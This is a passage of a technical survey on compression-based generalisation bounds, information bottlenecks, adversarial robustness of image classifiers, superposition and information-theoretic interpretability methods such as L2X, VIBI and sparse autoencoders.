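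The analyst can use any code fixed in advance, so researchers look for shorter ones. As *Bound to Disagree* (2026) explains, they train fewer parameters or round the weights more coarsely, and check that the network still performs well. Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound in 2017 for a small network with randomised weights on MNIST, and Zhou and colleagues later did so for compressed networks on ImageNet. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) cautions that such bounds hold for the compressed network and may not hold for the original. Sefidgaran and colleagues do not encode the weights. One version of their bound counts the bits needed to describe the network's predicted labels instead of its representations.

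### Sending a network without its weights

The description length L(model) + L(data given model) belongs to a two-part code, whose length depends on how precisely it states the weights. A prequential code sends only labels. Sender and receiver share the inputs, the starting weights and the training procedure, and then proceed as follows:

1. The sender codes the first block of labels, giving every class the same probability.
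2. Both sides train the network on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender codes the next block using the network's predictions, and they return to the second step until no labels are left.

At the end the receiver can train on all the labels and obtain the same final network as the sender. The regret is the extra cost of having had to learn along the way:

regret = length of the prequential code − final network's log-loss on the same labels.

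For the 1,000 coin tosses with 900 heads, the two-part code needed about 479 bits. A prequential code whose predictor gives heads the probability (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2) needs about 474 bits. Its regret, the excess over the code length with the bias known from the start, is about 5 bits.

In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ask what the regret measures in a deep network. If training is deterministic, they prove that

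expected regret ≥ H(W | training inputs).

The right-hand side is the average length of the best code for the trained weights, given the inputs and the probability that training produces each set of weights. If training involves random choices, the bound subtracts the entropy they contribute.

The theorem assumes near-interpolation, which means that the probability the trained network gives to all the training labels together is at least as high as the probability of inferring those labels from the weights. The assumption fails when a network fits its labels poorly or memorises them so thoroughly that the weights identify them almost uniquely. Yang and colleagues consider it typical because many sets of labels lead to the same weights, but they can't check it directly. The assumption seems doubtful for networks with millions of 32-bit weights, where changing one label will usually change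 the final weights at least slightly.

For deterministic training, a weaker result holds without this condition. Once the inputs are fixed, the labels determine the weights, so the weights can't have more entropy than the labels, and no code for the labels can be shorter on average than their entropy. The expected regret is therefore at least H(W | training inputs) minus the final training loss in bits. A weakness of this measure is that if every image has one correct label, the labels have no entropy once the images are known, so H(W | training inputs) is zero however complicated the network is. Only someone who already knows the correct labels and can rerun the training could use a code this short.

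Yang and colleagues also connect code lengths to the encoder term in Kawaguchi and colleagues' bound. The information an encoder holds about its training set can't exceed the entropy of the weights, which can't exceed the average length of any code for them. The term is therefore small when the weights have a short code. But the term includes information about the inputs, whereas the regret theorem assumes the inputs are known, so low regret alone doesn't guarantee that the term is small.

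In experiments, the regret tracks the gap closely. Across 540 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 to match Kawaguchi and colleagues' experiment, its Pearson correlation with the gap was 0.92, whether the gap was measured in loss or in error rate. The estimate of I(S;W) had correlations of only 0.25 for loss and 0.08 for error rate. On CIFAR-100, Yang and colleagues report correlations of 0.9 or higher across 99 networks. Three of these networks had a negative regret, which can't limit a code length, but they had fitted their training data badly and so didn't meet the near-interpolation assumption.

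This is useful evidence that regret predicts generalisation, but weaker evidence that short codes cause good generalisation. Each block of labels is new to the network when the sender codes it, so regret per example is an average loss on unseen examples minus the final training loss. That is very nearly a direct measurement of the generalisation gap. On CIFAR-10, for example, the last of 40 blocks holds about 1,800 of the 15,000 images, and a network trained on the other 13,200 predicts their labels. Yang and colleagues don't need a separate test set, because they test the network on each block before training on it.

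Their theorem that turns regret into a guarantee on test errors doesn't help, because it is vacuous whatever the regret. It considers m + n examples split at random into m for training and n for testing, and the code has to specify which split was used. The number of possible splits is the binomial coefficient C(m+n, m). If a model is right on exactly m of the examples, a random split has a probability of 1/C(m+n, m) of putting all of them in the training set, which leaves the model wrong on every test example. The proof divides its permitted chance of error by C(m+n, m), which makes it smaller than this probability, so the guarantee can't rule out even this outcome.

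### Bounds for language models

A language model has far more weights than training documents, so generalisation bounds based on the number of documents require extreme compression of the model. Finzi and colleagues base their bounds on the number of tokens instead. They study models trained with about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the best use of a fixed amount of computation, and test their theory on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters.

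In a typical example, each weight takes 3 bits and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. The bound then allows a loss about 1.8 nats per token above the training loss of about 2 nats. Random guessing gives a loss of about 11 nats, so the bound is informative, though loose. An extra 1.8 nats means the correct token gets a probability about six times lower on average. The bound is tighter for larger models because their losses vary less from token to token and rounding their weights raises their loss less.

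The guarantee applies to fresh draws of the next token in the same training contexts. It therefore limits how far the model has overfitted the particular words that followed those contexts, but doesn't cover performance on new documents. It also applies only to a rounded and smoothed version of the model.

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, use a shorter code to obtain the tightest bounds so far for models with billions of parameters. They object that a prequential code has to reproduce the exact training data, including its randomness. For a coin that lands on one side 90% of the time, such a code still uses an average of 0.469 bits per toss after the model has learnt the bias. They also call regret a non-rigorous estimate of a model's size, because subtracting the data's share of the code length doesn't leave a code from which someone could recover the model.

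Their method trains a student network on text that the student itself generates. At each step the student proposes many batches from a shared random seed, and a stronger teacher network selects one in such a way that the selected batch follows the teacher's distribution. The code records only the number of the selected batch, which takes about

D(teacher‖student) bits

plus a small overhead. When the two networks agree, almost nothing needs recording. The receiver regenerates the selected batches and trains an identical student, without ever having the teacher.

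For compute-optimal models, the code takes about 1 bit per parameter. In Finzi and colleagues' formula, going from 3 bits to 1 would cut the largest term from about 1.2 nats to 0.4. Qiu and colleagues' PAC-Bayes bound beats bounds based on rounding the weights to 4 bits, even if we assume that rounding does no damage. It also tightens with scale, and at equal loss, larger models have shorter codes. This is the best evidence that large networks learn much simpler functions than their weights could express. The guarantee applies to the student, although its loss closely follows the teacher's.

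### Short codes and readable weights

At 1 bit per parameter, the code for a model with a billion parameters is still a billion bits long. The bound is informative because the model has trained on about 20 billion tokens, so the code is only a twentieth of a bit per token. Generalisation depends on the code's length relative to the amount of data, but a reader has to deal with the whole code.

A short code can also be unreadable, like the program that plays chess by trying every continuation. Prequential and requential codes have the same drawback, since the receiver decodes them by repeating the training. Someone reading a requential code would see a long list of batch numbers, and decoding it would give them an ordinary network that is as hard to understand as any other.

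A code could instead use parts that people recognise. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) derives a bound from the choice of P concepts out of m, which takes at most P ln(em/P) nats to record, and adds penalties for what the chosen concepts miss. Choosing 1,000 concepts out of 16,000 takes at most about 5,400 bits. But the proof only requires the number of possible choices to be limited, so it would work equally well if the concepts meant nothing to people. Conversely, a table of house prices by postcode may need a long code, yet anyone can look up an entry and see exactly why the model gave its answer.

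## Whether compression makes networks robust, and robust networks readable

A short code for the weights limits a network's errors on new examples from the same source, but an attacker chooses inputs that the source would almost never produce. According to the bottleneck view, compression should also help against these inputs and make networks easier to read. Most of the experiments test whether it helps against attacks. The evidence on readability comes mainly from networks made robust by training on attacked images rather than by compression.

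### Why discarding detail might stop an attack

The simplest attack on an image classifier, the fast gradient sign (FGS) attack, calculates how the loss changes with each pixel and moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises it:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓ loss).

Tiny changes add up because they all push the score the same way. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, with weights of size 0.05. Moving each pixel by 0.1 against the correct answer shifts the score by 784 × 0.1 × 0.05, or about 3.9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so they typically shift it by only about 0.14.

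A layer that discards the information in those pixels would block the attack. The noise in Alemi and colleagues' bottleneck might also hide small shifts. If an attack moves a cloud of spread 1 by 0.1, the divergence between the old and new clouds is 0.007 bits, so the decoder can hardly tell them apart. But the penalty on I(X;T) doesn't stop the encoder from amplifying the same change into a shift of 5, which gives a divergence of 18 bits.

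### Gains on the first tests

Papers on four bottleneck methods reported large gains in robust accuracy, the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. Some of the tests used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and keeps the total change within ε. This ε limits either the largest change in any pixel (L∞) or the overall length of the change (L2).

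| Bottleneck | Test | Ordinary network | With the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational | ImageNet, 30 images, attacks aimed at the label "soccer ball" | resisted none | resisted 43% |
| Conditional entropy | CIFAR-10, L2 PGD | 66% correct | over 80% correct |
| HSIC | CIFAR-10, L∞ PGD, 20 steps | 8.6% correct | 34.9% correct |
| Adversarial | MNIST, FGS with ε = 0.1 | 7.9% correct | 72.1% correct |

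The first row overstates the variational bottleneck's success. The attack by Alemi and colleagues failed to get 13 of the 30 images labeled "soccer ball", but it made the network misclassify all 30. The attacks did need to be about seven times larger than those on a comparable network without the bottleneck, and people could often see them. On MNIST, networks were surprisingly robust even when β was close to zero, so that there was almost no pressure to compress. Alemi and colleagues attribute this to the mathematical form of their classifier.

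The conditional entropy bottleneck penalises I(X;T|Y), the information about the input beyond what the label accounts for. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (Fischer and Alemi, 2020) compared it with adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked versions of its images. A network trained on L∞ attacks scored only 45.7% on the L2 attack. The bottleneck networks were also more accurate on unaltered images, at 93.9% to 95.1% against its 87.3%. However, Fischer and Alemi had removed batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales activations. With it, bottleneck networks of the same design rarely exceeded 10% on L∞ attacks, so the gain in robustness depended on more than compression.

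Wang, Jian and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness*, replaced mutual information with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). This measures dependence by checking whether pairs of examples that are similar in one variable are also similar in the other. Their loss is

classification loss + λₓ Σ HSIC(X,Tⱼ) − λ_y Σ HSIC(Y,Tⱼ),

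summed over the layers Tⱼ. On CIFAR-10 the more robust network's last hidden layer depended more on the input than the ordinary network's did, with an HSIC of 6.07 against 3.45. Its dependence on the label also rose, from 4.76 to 8.30. Less dependence on the input therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least in that layer.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a low HSIC(X,T) limits how much an attack changes the output, but the theorem assumes that the inputs are normally distributed. As stated, it bounds the average effect of applying the same change to every input, whereas a real attacker chooses a different change for each one.

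Zhai and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Information Bottleneck*, train a second network to estimate I(X;T) while the first learns to lower the estimate. Robustness peaked at the "knee" of the bottleneck curve, where keeping more information about the input stops adding much about the label. Stronger compression lowered both clean and robust accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and has no explicit penalty on information, did better in some tests, such as FGS with ε = 0.05 on CIFAR-10 (46.5% against 41.8%).

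### Stronger attacks

A failed attack doesn't prove that a network is robust, because a better attack might succeed. Korshunova, Stutz, Alemi and colleagues (2021) retested the variational and conditional entropy bottlenecks in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*. They suspected gradient obfuscation, in which the loss is so flat or jagged around an image that gradients no longer lead to the inputs that fool the network.

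One warning sign came from FGS attacks on MNIST with ε = 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 can turn every image the same solid grey, so no classifier should beat the 10% accuracy expected from guessing. The bottleneck networks did, which means the attack failed to find changes that would have fooled them. Korshunova and colleagues then ran PGD with ε = 0.2 from many random starting points, counting an image as safe only if every attempt failed. Robust accuracy fell to zero as the number of attempts grew. With ε = 0.1 and enough attempts, the bottleneck networks proved less robust than an ordinary one.

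On CIFAR-10, a single run of 20-step PGD was so unreliable that some undefended networks had higher accuracy under attack than the 45.8% reported for an adversarially trained one. A combination of stronger attacks reduced the undefended networks' accuracy to zero. The best conditional entropy network still had 15.8% accuracy, but results varied widely between networks that differed only in their random initialization. Korshunova and colleagues could not conclude whether bottlenecks add any robustness, and suggest that these networks may resist much smaller changes to the input.

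*The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020) offered evidence against gradient obfuscation. Attacks designed on two other networks and transferred to a bottleneck network were even less successful than direct attacks. Transferred attacks don't need the target's gradients, but their failure may show only that the networks have different weaknesses, so it can't outweigh successful direct attacks.

Korshunova and colleagues did not test the other two methods. The 34.9% for the HSIC bottleneck comes from the same kind of 20-step attack that made undefended networks look robust, and Wang and colleagues call the gain without adversarial training modest. There is better evidence from AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Under it, adding the penalty to adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 43.4% to 44.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 86.6% to 91.6% on MNIST. Zhai and Zhang used only FGS,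 a targeted version of FGS, and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, so their figures could fall as far as those for the variational bottleneck did.

### When faint evidence brings accuracy

Adversarial training does survive strong attacks, but it reduces clean accuracy. Fischer and Alemi cite falls from 95.5% to 87.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 78.8% to 62.3% on ImageNet. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues proposed a simple model in 2018 in which some such loss is unavoidable. The label y is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

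x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x_{d+1} are independent draws from a bell curve with mean ηy and variance 1.

Korshunova and colleagues use p = 0.95, d = 100 and η = 0.3. The strong feature, x₁, gives 95% accuracy on its own. Each weak feature is right 62% of the time, but the sign of the weak features' sum is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can move each feature by 2η = 0.6 can't change the sign of x₁, but can move the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The sign of the sum is then wrong 99.9% of the time.

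The theorem covers every possible classifier. If its ordinary error rate is δ, p is at least one half and the attacker can move each feature by at least 2η, then

robust accuracy ≤ [p/(1 − p)] δ.

With p = 0.95 and an error rate of 1%, robust accuracy is at most 19 × 1% = 19%. At an error rate of 5%, the limit is 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature achieves.

The proof compares attacked inputs with ordinary inputs of the opposite class. After an attack on an example with y = 1, the weak features have the same distribution as when y = −1, while the strong feature still indicates 1 in 95% of cases. Ordinary examples with y = −1 show this combination only 5% of the time, when their strong feature is wrong. To classify the attacked examples correctly, a classifier must answer 1 for this combination, which is an error on the ordinary examples. The combination is 19 times as common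 under attack, so each percentage point of ordinary error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

The result depends on the strong feature being imperfect. If p were 1, a classifier could be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. The result also assumes that an attacker can reverse all the other evidence, and Korshunova and colleagues note that such a change might alter the true label. Under the model's own probabilities, an attacked input usually does belong to the other class. This conflicts with the usual requirement that an attack be too small to change a person's answer.

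Another reply comes from Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues, who found in 2020 that differently labelled images in standard data sets are further apart than typical attacks can move them. A classifier that is both accurate and robust therefore exists for those images, even if current training methods don't find it. The model shows how a trade-off can arise, but it doesn't establish that image recognition has one.

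In *On The Uncertainty Principle of Neural Networks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) claim that the trade-off is inevitable for neural networks in general. They treat the normalised loss as if it were a quantum wave function and derive a lower limit on the product of the spread of pixel values and the spread of gradients. The limit applies to inaccurate networks as well as accurate ones, and only a schematic example connects it to accuracy. One of their own networks also improved in both respects between its first and fiftieth pass through MNIST, with clean accuracy rising from 98.7% to 99.6% and robust accuracy from 90.9% to 98.3%.

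The Tsipras model also shows why a bottleneck may choose the fragile evidence. Korshunova and colleagues suggest that compression should make a network focus on the strong feature. But each of these one-bit summaries retains the same amount of information about the input:

| Summary T | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sign of the strong feature | 1 bit | 0.71 bits | 95% | 95% |
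| sign of the sum of the weak features | 1 bit | 0.99 bits | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The fragile summary scores better on the bottleneck objective for every positive weight on label information. Korshunova and colleagues trained a variational bottleneck on this model and found that it was more robust than a linear classifier only if the noise stayed on during testing.

They found a similar failure in a problem where a network can be robust without losing accuracy. The sign of one widely spread feature always gives the label, and a second feature, much closer to zero, agrees with it 90% of the time. One bit from the first feature is enough to predict the label, but the trained bottleneck also used the second feature, which an attacker could exploit by shifting that feature by 1.

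### What adversarial training removes

Even if compression doesn't reliably make networks robust, making them robust might compress them. Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, begin with how much a small change δ can alter a representation:

maximum of D(p(t|x+δ)‖p(t|x)) ≈ (ε²/2) λ₁,

where ε is the length of δ. Here λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, which records how sensitive T is to changes of x in each direction. Adversarial training penalises this largest value. Training with random noise penalises the average over all directions, which can be far smaller. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so if a network is sensitive in just one direction, the average is 3,072 times smaller than the maximum. A network can therefore cope well with random noise and remain easy to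 attack.

Ordinary mutual information misses this change. People can often reconstruct an image from a robust network's last hidden layer by searching for an input that produces the same activations, even when the image is unlike any in the training data. Terzi and colleagues instead use "effective information", the information about the input that survives when they add noise to the weights. They add the most noise where it least affects the loss, so any information it destroys is information that the classifier was barely using. The result is approximately

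H(X) − average of ½ log₂[(2πe)^k / |F|],

where F is the Fisher matrix, |F| its determinant and k the number of dimensions. Halving the sensitivities recorded in F in 100 directions removes 50 bits. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, none of which can exceed the largest, so pushing the largest down limits the effective information.

In experiments with a residual network on CIFAR-10, stronger adversarial training left less information in the weights, meaning that the weights could tolerate more noise. The reduction in effective information is good evidence that robust networks rely on less of their input, but it gives no reason to expect that any method of lowering information will produce robustness.

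The unused information can still help with other tasks. Terzi and colleagues report that a linear classifier trained on a robust network's features often does better on a new task than one trained on an ordinary network's features, especially when the new task is very different from the original. A representation that kept only the label would not allow this.

### Clearer gradients and features

The gradient of a network's output with respect to each pixel can serve as a heat map of what the network responds to. For ordinary image classifiers this map often looks like static, whereas for robust ones it tends to follow the outlines of objects. Logan Engstrom and colleagues reported in 2019 that the individual features of robust networks are also more readable, in that they correspond better to things people recognise. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues,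 2025) cites evidence that making networks more readable can also make them more robust, since penalising large gradients or smoothing explanations can make them harder to attack.

The Tsipras model offers a possible reason. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has a nonzero gradient for that input alone, and a person can describe the classifier in a sentence. One that adds up the weak features spreads its gradient over a hundred inputs, none of which means much alone. In this model, the more robust classifier is also easier to read, but it is almost five percentage points less accurate.

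The noisy map of an ordinary network may still be faithful, because both maps are exact derivatives and an ordinary network may really depend on faint, scattered patterns. In that case, adversarial training produces a different model that is easier to explain, rather than a better explanation of the original. A clear picture also doesn't guarantee that the network follows a sensible rule. Terzi and colleagues reconstructed what a robust network responded to in CIFAR-10 images and found that it associated green with frogs. The reconstruction exposed this shortcut, but the network still relied on it.

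### Superposition as a shared cause

Superposition could explain why robustness and readability often improve together. A layer can represent more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, provided that few are active at once. A neuron may then respond to several unrelated features, which makes it hard to read. Nelson Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the overlap also helps attackers. If 100 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, an attacker who activates each by 0.05 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 to the target. Ordinary inputs activate too few features for this interference to build up.

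Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that squeeze 100 features through 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was active. When features were rarer, the network packed more of them into each dimension, and attacks did more damage to its reconstructions. However, vulnerability dipped when pairs of features shared a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Changing how often features are active also changes the test data, but they argue that this should weaken the trend rather than create it.

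They also tested the reverse effect and found that adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. Ordinary networks had about twice as much interference between features as robust ones. Robust networks were often harder to attack than expected from their amount of superposition, so how the features overlap matters as well as how many there are.

The evidence from real networks is less direct. Nobody can set the amount of superposition in a ResNet-18 image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, which are candidate features, and reconstructs each activation vector from only a few of them. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and know of no other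 explanation. Another possible explanation is that a robust network's activations vary in fewer ways, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not features overlap.

PGD attacks also activated far more dictionary features than clean images did, 351 compared with 126 in the last stage of the network. One would expect this if attacks exploit interference, but the difference doesn't show how much of the vulnerability comes from superposition.

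### Counting effective features

Bereska and colleagues propose a measure of superposition based on entropy. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations and calculate each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs. The number of effective features is

F = e^{H(p)}, where H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

and the amount of superposition is ψ = F/N, where N is the number of neurons. Four equally active features give F = 4. If their shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.75 bits and F is 2^1.75, or about 3.4. In a layer of two neurons, ψ would be 1.7.

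Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on 100 small networks that compressed 20 features into five neurons. Values calculated from sparse autoencoders correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated directly from the networks' weights. F depends on the autoencoder's settings, so they recommend comparing networks measured in the same way instead of treating F as a literal number of features.

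They also describe F as the fewest neurons that could hold the features without interference, but this is not generally true. Suppose one feature has 90% of the activation and 100 others have 0.1% each. F is about 2.2, but holding all 101 features without interference takes 101 neurons. F gives little weight to rare features, even though an attacker can activate them deliberately.

Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can either reduce or increase superposition, depending on the difficulty of the task and the size of the network, whereas it should always reduce superposition if superposition causes vulnerability. The number of effective features rose to as much as twice its original level when networks had to distinguish only two classes, but fell by up to 60% with ten. Single-layer networks with eight hidden units lost features on every task tested, while those with 512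 gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half their effective features, while the number in late layers rose up to fourfold. The late layers' gains disappeared in a network a quarter as wide.

Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity add features for defence, while those without it have to prune them. This could reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose small networks had five times as many features as hidden units and whose ResNet-18 had to distinguish the thousand classes of ImageNet. Some patterns remain unexplained, such as the one in three-class tasks, where moderate adversarial training raised the feature count and stronger training lowered it. The results still count against the simple version of the hypothesis, because a network can become more robust while its measured superposition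 rises.

### One quantity for accuracy, robustness and readability

None of these quantities tracks all three properties. I(X;T) and I(T;Y) together favour the fragile summary in the Tsipras model, because neither depends on how far an attacker must move an input to change T. The Fisher information does depend on that distance, but it is zero for a network that gives every input the same answer, so a low value doesn't indicate whether a network is accurate. Like mutual information, it is also the same for a readable layer and a reversibly scrambled copy of it.

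The number of effective features, F, has a similar limitation. Suppose each feature has its own neuron, and a rotation then spreads every feature across all the neurons. The individual neurons become much harder to read, but F doesn't change because a sparse autoencoder can rotate its dictionary to match. F also doesn't measure information about the label, and adversarial training can raise or lower it.

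Accuracy depends on the labels, robustness on which changes to an input count as small, and readability on what a particular person can follow. Compression can improve all three by removing irrelevant detail that causes overfitting, makes the network easier to attack and clutters the explanation. When the detail is faint but predictive, as in the Tsipras model, removing it can make a network more robust and easier to read, but less accurate.

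## Whether information measures pick out good explanations

Researchers can also measure the explanation itself in bits, by its length and how much information it gives about the model's output. Most of these methods are applied post hoc, to a trained model, so they do not reduce its accuracy. Their value depends on whether explanations that score well are faithful to the model and whether people understand them.

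### Choosing the most informative features

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, treat an explanation as the k input features that reveal most about the model's output. If Y is that output and X_S the chosen features, their method, L2X, looks for the selection rule that maximises

I(X_S;Y).

The best rule provably picks, for each input, the features that minimise the expected value of −log P(Y|x_S). This is the average number of bits needed to send the model's output to someone who sees only those features.

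There are about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose ten words from 400, too many to try, so L2X trains two networks together. A selector scores the features, and a predictor estimates the model's output from the top-scoring ones, with the rest set to zero. The predictor's log-loss gives a lower bound on the information, as the decoder's log-loss does in Alemi and colleagues' bottleneck.

Chen and colleagues tested L2X on a network that classifies film reviews, averaging 231 words, as positive or negative. The classification stayed the same for 90.8% of reviews when the network received only the ten words that L2X had selected. A second network, which distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, classified 95.8% of images the same way when it received only four of the 49 patches in each image.

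These checks matter because the objective alone doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. If "Francisco" always follows "San" and the model uses only "San", both words carry the same information about the output. The selector could also signal the answer through its choice of words, by highlighting the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one. The predictor would soon learn this signal and reproduce the model's answers perfectly, even if the highlighted words were "the" and "it". According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), the information-theoretic reading of L2X holds only if the predictor gives the true probability of the output given the values of the selected features. A predictor that has learnt the selector's signal doesn't give that probability. Feeding the highlighted words back to the original model exposes both problems, because that model doesn't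 use "Francisco" and never learnt the signal.

Bang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach*, add a charge for length. Their method, VIBI, maximises

I(t;y) − β I(x;t),

where x is the input, t the selected part of it and y the model's output. It selects whole chunks that people recognise, such as words or patches of an image, and L2X is the special case β = 0. Bang and colleagues argue that the charge discourages redundancy, so that "great, thought-provoking" beats "great, great" as an explanation of a good review. But the charge they compute is the divergence between the selector's probabilities for each position and a fixed distribution. It takes no account of what the words at those positions mean, so it has no direct way to penalise a repeated word.

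VIBI's second network reproduced the original model's answers more often than L2X's in nine of ten settings. With four patches per handwritten digit, VIBI's rate was 77.5% and L2X's was 65.0%. With five words per film review, the rates were 65.7% and 63.8%. The selector and the second network train together, so they could score well on this measure by cheating in the way described above.

A test in immunology is more persuasive, because it used the explanations to decide which predictions to trust. Bang and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether a T-cell receptor binds to a protein fragment. It found 79% of the true bindings in one database but only 40% in another. In the second database, the model recognised bindings significantly better when VIBI highlighted the same amino acids in the same positions as it had for a receptor in the first.

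### What the network can do without

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, put a bottleneck inside a trained image classifier. They replace each activation R in one layer with a mixture

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε,

where ε is noise with the same mean and spread as R. For each image, they adjust the values of λ to minimise

classification loss + β × information passed.

The information at each position is the divergence of Z from pure noise. An activation one standard deviation above its mean passes about 7.2 bits at λ = 0.993, where the search starts, 0.64 bits at λ = 0.5, and none at λ = 0. Adding up the information at each position gives a heat map measured in bits. In a photograph of monkeys, the faces score up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree scores close to zero.

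Because the calculation never underestimates the information, a score of zero guarantees that the network can classify the image without that region. Schulz and colleagues point out that the network may still use the region when there is no noise. For example, if a photograph shows two dogs, the method may hide one of them. It also tends to remove evidence against the chosen label, and the network usually ends up almost certain of its answer. The map therefore shows what is enough to produce the label, which may differ from what the network used to reach it.

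The guarantee also applies to positions in an inner layer, where each activation combines information from a patch of the image. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) adapts the method to find the input features themselves.

Schulz and colleagues compared their maps with ten other methods. In one test, they covered an image tile by tile, first in order of relevance and then in reverse, and measured the gap between the two curves. On a ResNet-50 network, their method scored 0.572 and the best rival 0.565. This difference means little, because they had tuned their own method on the same measure and run the rivals with the settings their inventors recommended. A check with random weights is better evidence of faithfulness. The maps changed markedly when Schulz and colleagues randomised the network's last layer, whereas those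 from two older methods stayed similar even when much of the network was random.

The largest gain came in a test of whether the highest-scoring pixels fell inside a box drawn around the object. On the ResNet-50, 62.0% did, compared with 46.8% for the best competing method. The test measures plausibility more than faithfulness. As Schulz and colleagues note, a map that highlights the tracks instead of the train may accurately describe a network that relies on tracks.

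*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) borrows its approach from lossy compression, which seeks the smallest error for a given length of message. A mask s keeps some parts of the input x, and random values v replace the others. The best mask minimises

average of d(Φ(x), Φ(s⊙x + (1−s)⊙v)),

where Φ is the network, d measures the change in its output and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The "rate" is the number of parts kept, which has an upper limit, so this method counts features where Schulz and colleagues count bits.

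Whether the measure picks out a good explanation depends on the replacement values, v. If the photograph shows a black cat and v is always black, hiding the cat changes nothing, so the best mask can leave the cat out. *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes later versions whose replacement values better resemble real data. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) also lets the mask act on descriptions of the input other than raw pixels, and applies the method to images, audio and simulations of cities.

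### What the reader already knows

All these methods give every reader the same explanation. Jung and Nardelli object to this in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning* (2020). They choose the explanation e that maximises

I(e;ŷ|u),

where ŷ is the model's prediction and u summarises what the user already knows. Suppose a model gives patients one of four equally common risk grades, one for each combination of age group and smoking status. Each fact carries 1 bit about the grade, so L2X has no reason to prefer either. A doctor who already knows the patient's age group learns 0 bits from hearing it again and 1 bit from the smoking status.

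*Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) applies the same idea to training. The method seeks an accurate model whose predictions have a low conditional entropy H(ŷ|u), so that a user can largely anticipate them. In the paper's example, the model detects hate speech and u records whether a post contains certain keywords. If a model flags exactly the posts with keywords, its predictions have a conditional entropy of zero, but it misses abuse phrased in other words. Because the method changes the model, it can reduce accuracy.

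Both measures come closer than L2X to measuring what a reader gains. But like ordinary mutual information, they assume an ideal reader, so a model that flags exactly the posts *without* keywords also has an entropy of zero. The researcher must also decide what to record in u, and a few keywords only crudely summarize what anyone knows about abuse.

### Dictionaries as codes

Sparse autoencoders explain a layer's activations instead of a single prediction. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat them as a way to send activations to a friend. The sender states which dictionary features are active and how strongly, and the friend's decoder adds up the corresponding directions. For each token this takes at most about

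L₀ (B + log₂ D) bits,

where L₀ is the number of active features, B the bits needed for each strength and D the size of the dictionary. They compare three codes for a layer of the language model GPT-2, with B = 7:

| Code | Active features | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| the neurons themselves | 768 | none needed | 5,376 |
| a typical sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
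| one entry for every possible 128-token text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last code, but they multiply by B, although their formula adds it. The autoencoder's code is the shortest with either calculation. The comparison slightly favors the autoencoder, because its reconstruction captures only 93% of the variance, while the other two codes lose nothing.

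The friend also needs the decoder. At 8 bits per number, the autoencoder's decoder takes about 154 million bits to send, or 1.5 bits per token when spread over 100 million tokens. The third code's dictionary would be impossible to send.

Researchers usually train these autoencoders to be as sparse as possible for a given error. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose fixing the error and choosing the dictionary with the shortest total description. When they tried this on images of handwritten digits, narrow dictionaries with many active features learned small fragments, and very wide ones learned whole digits, much like stored examples. The dictionary with the shortest description was between these two in width, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. The result is appealing, but the evidence that strokes are more interpretable is the researchers' own visual impression.

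Sparsity and description length can rank explanations differently. In the first four rows of the table, A and B are each active 10% of the time. In the last two rows, 20% of inputs concern animals, and half of those concern birds.

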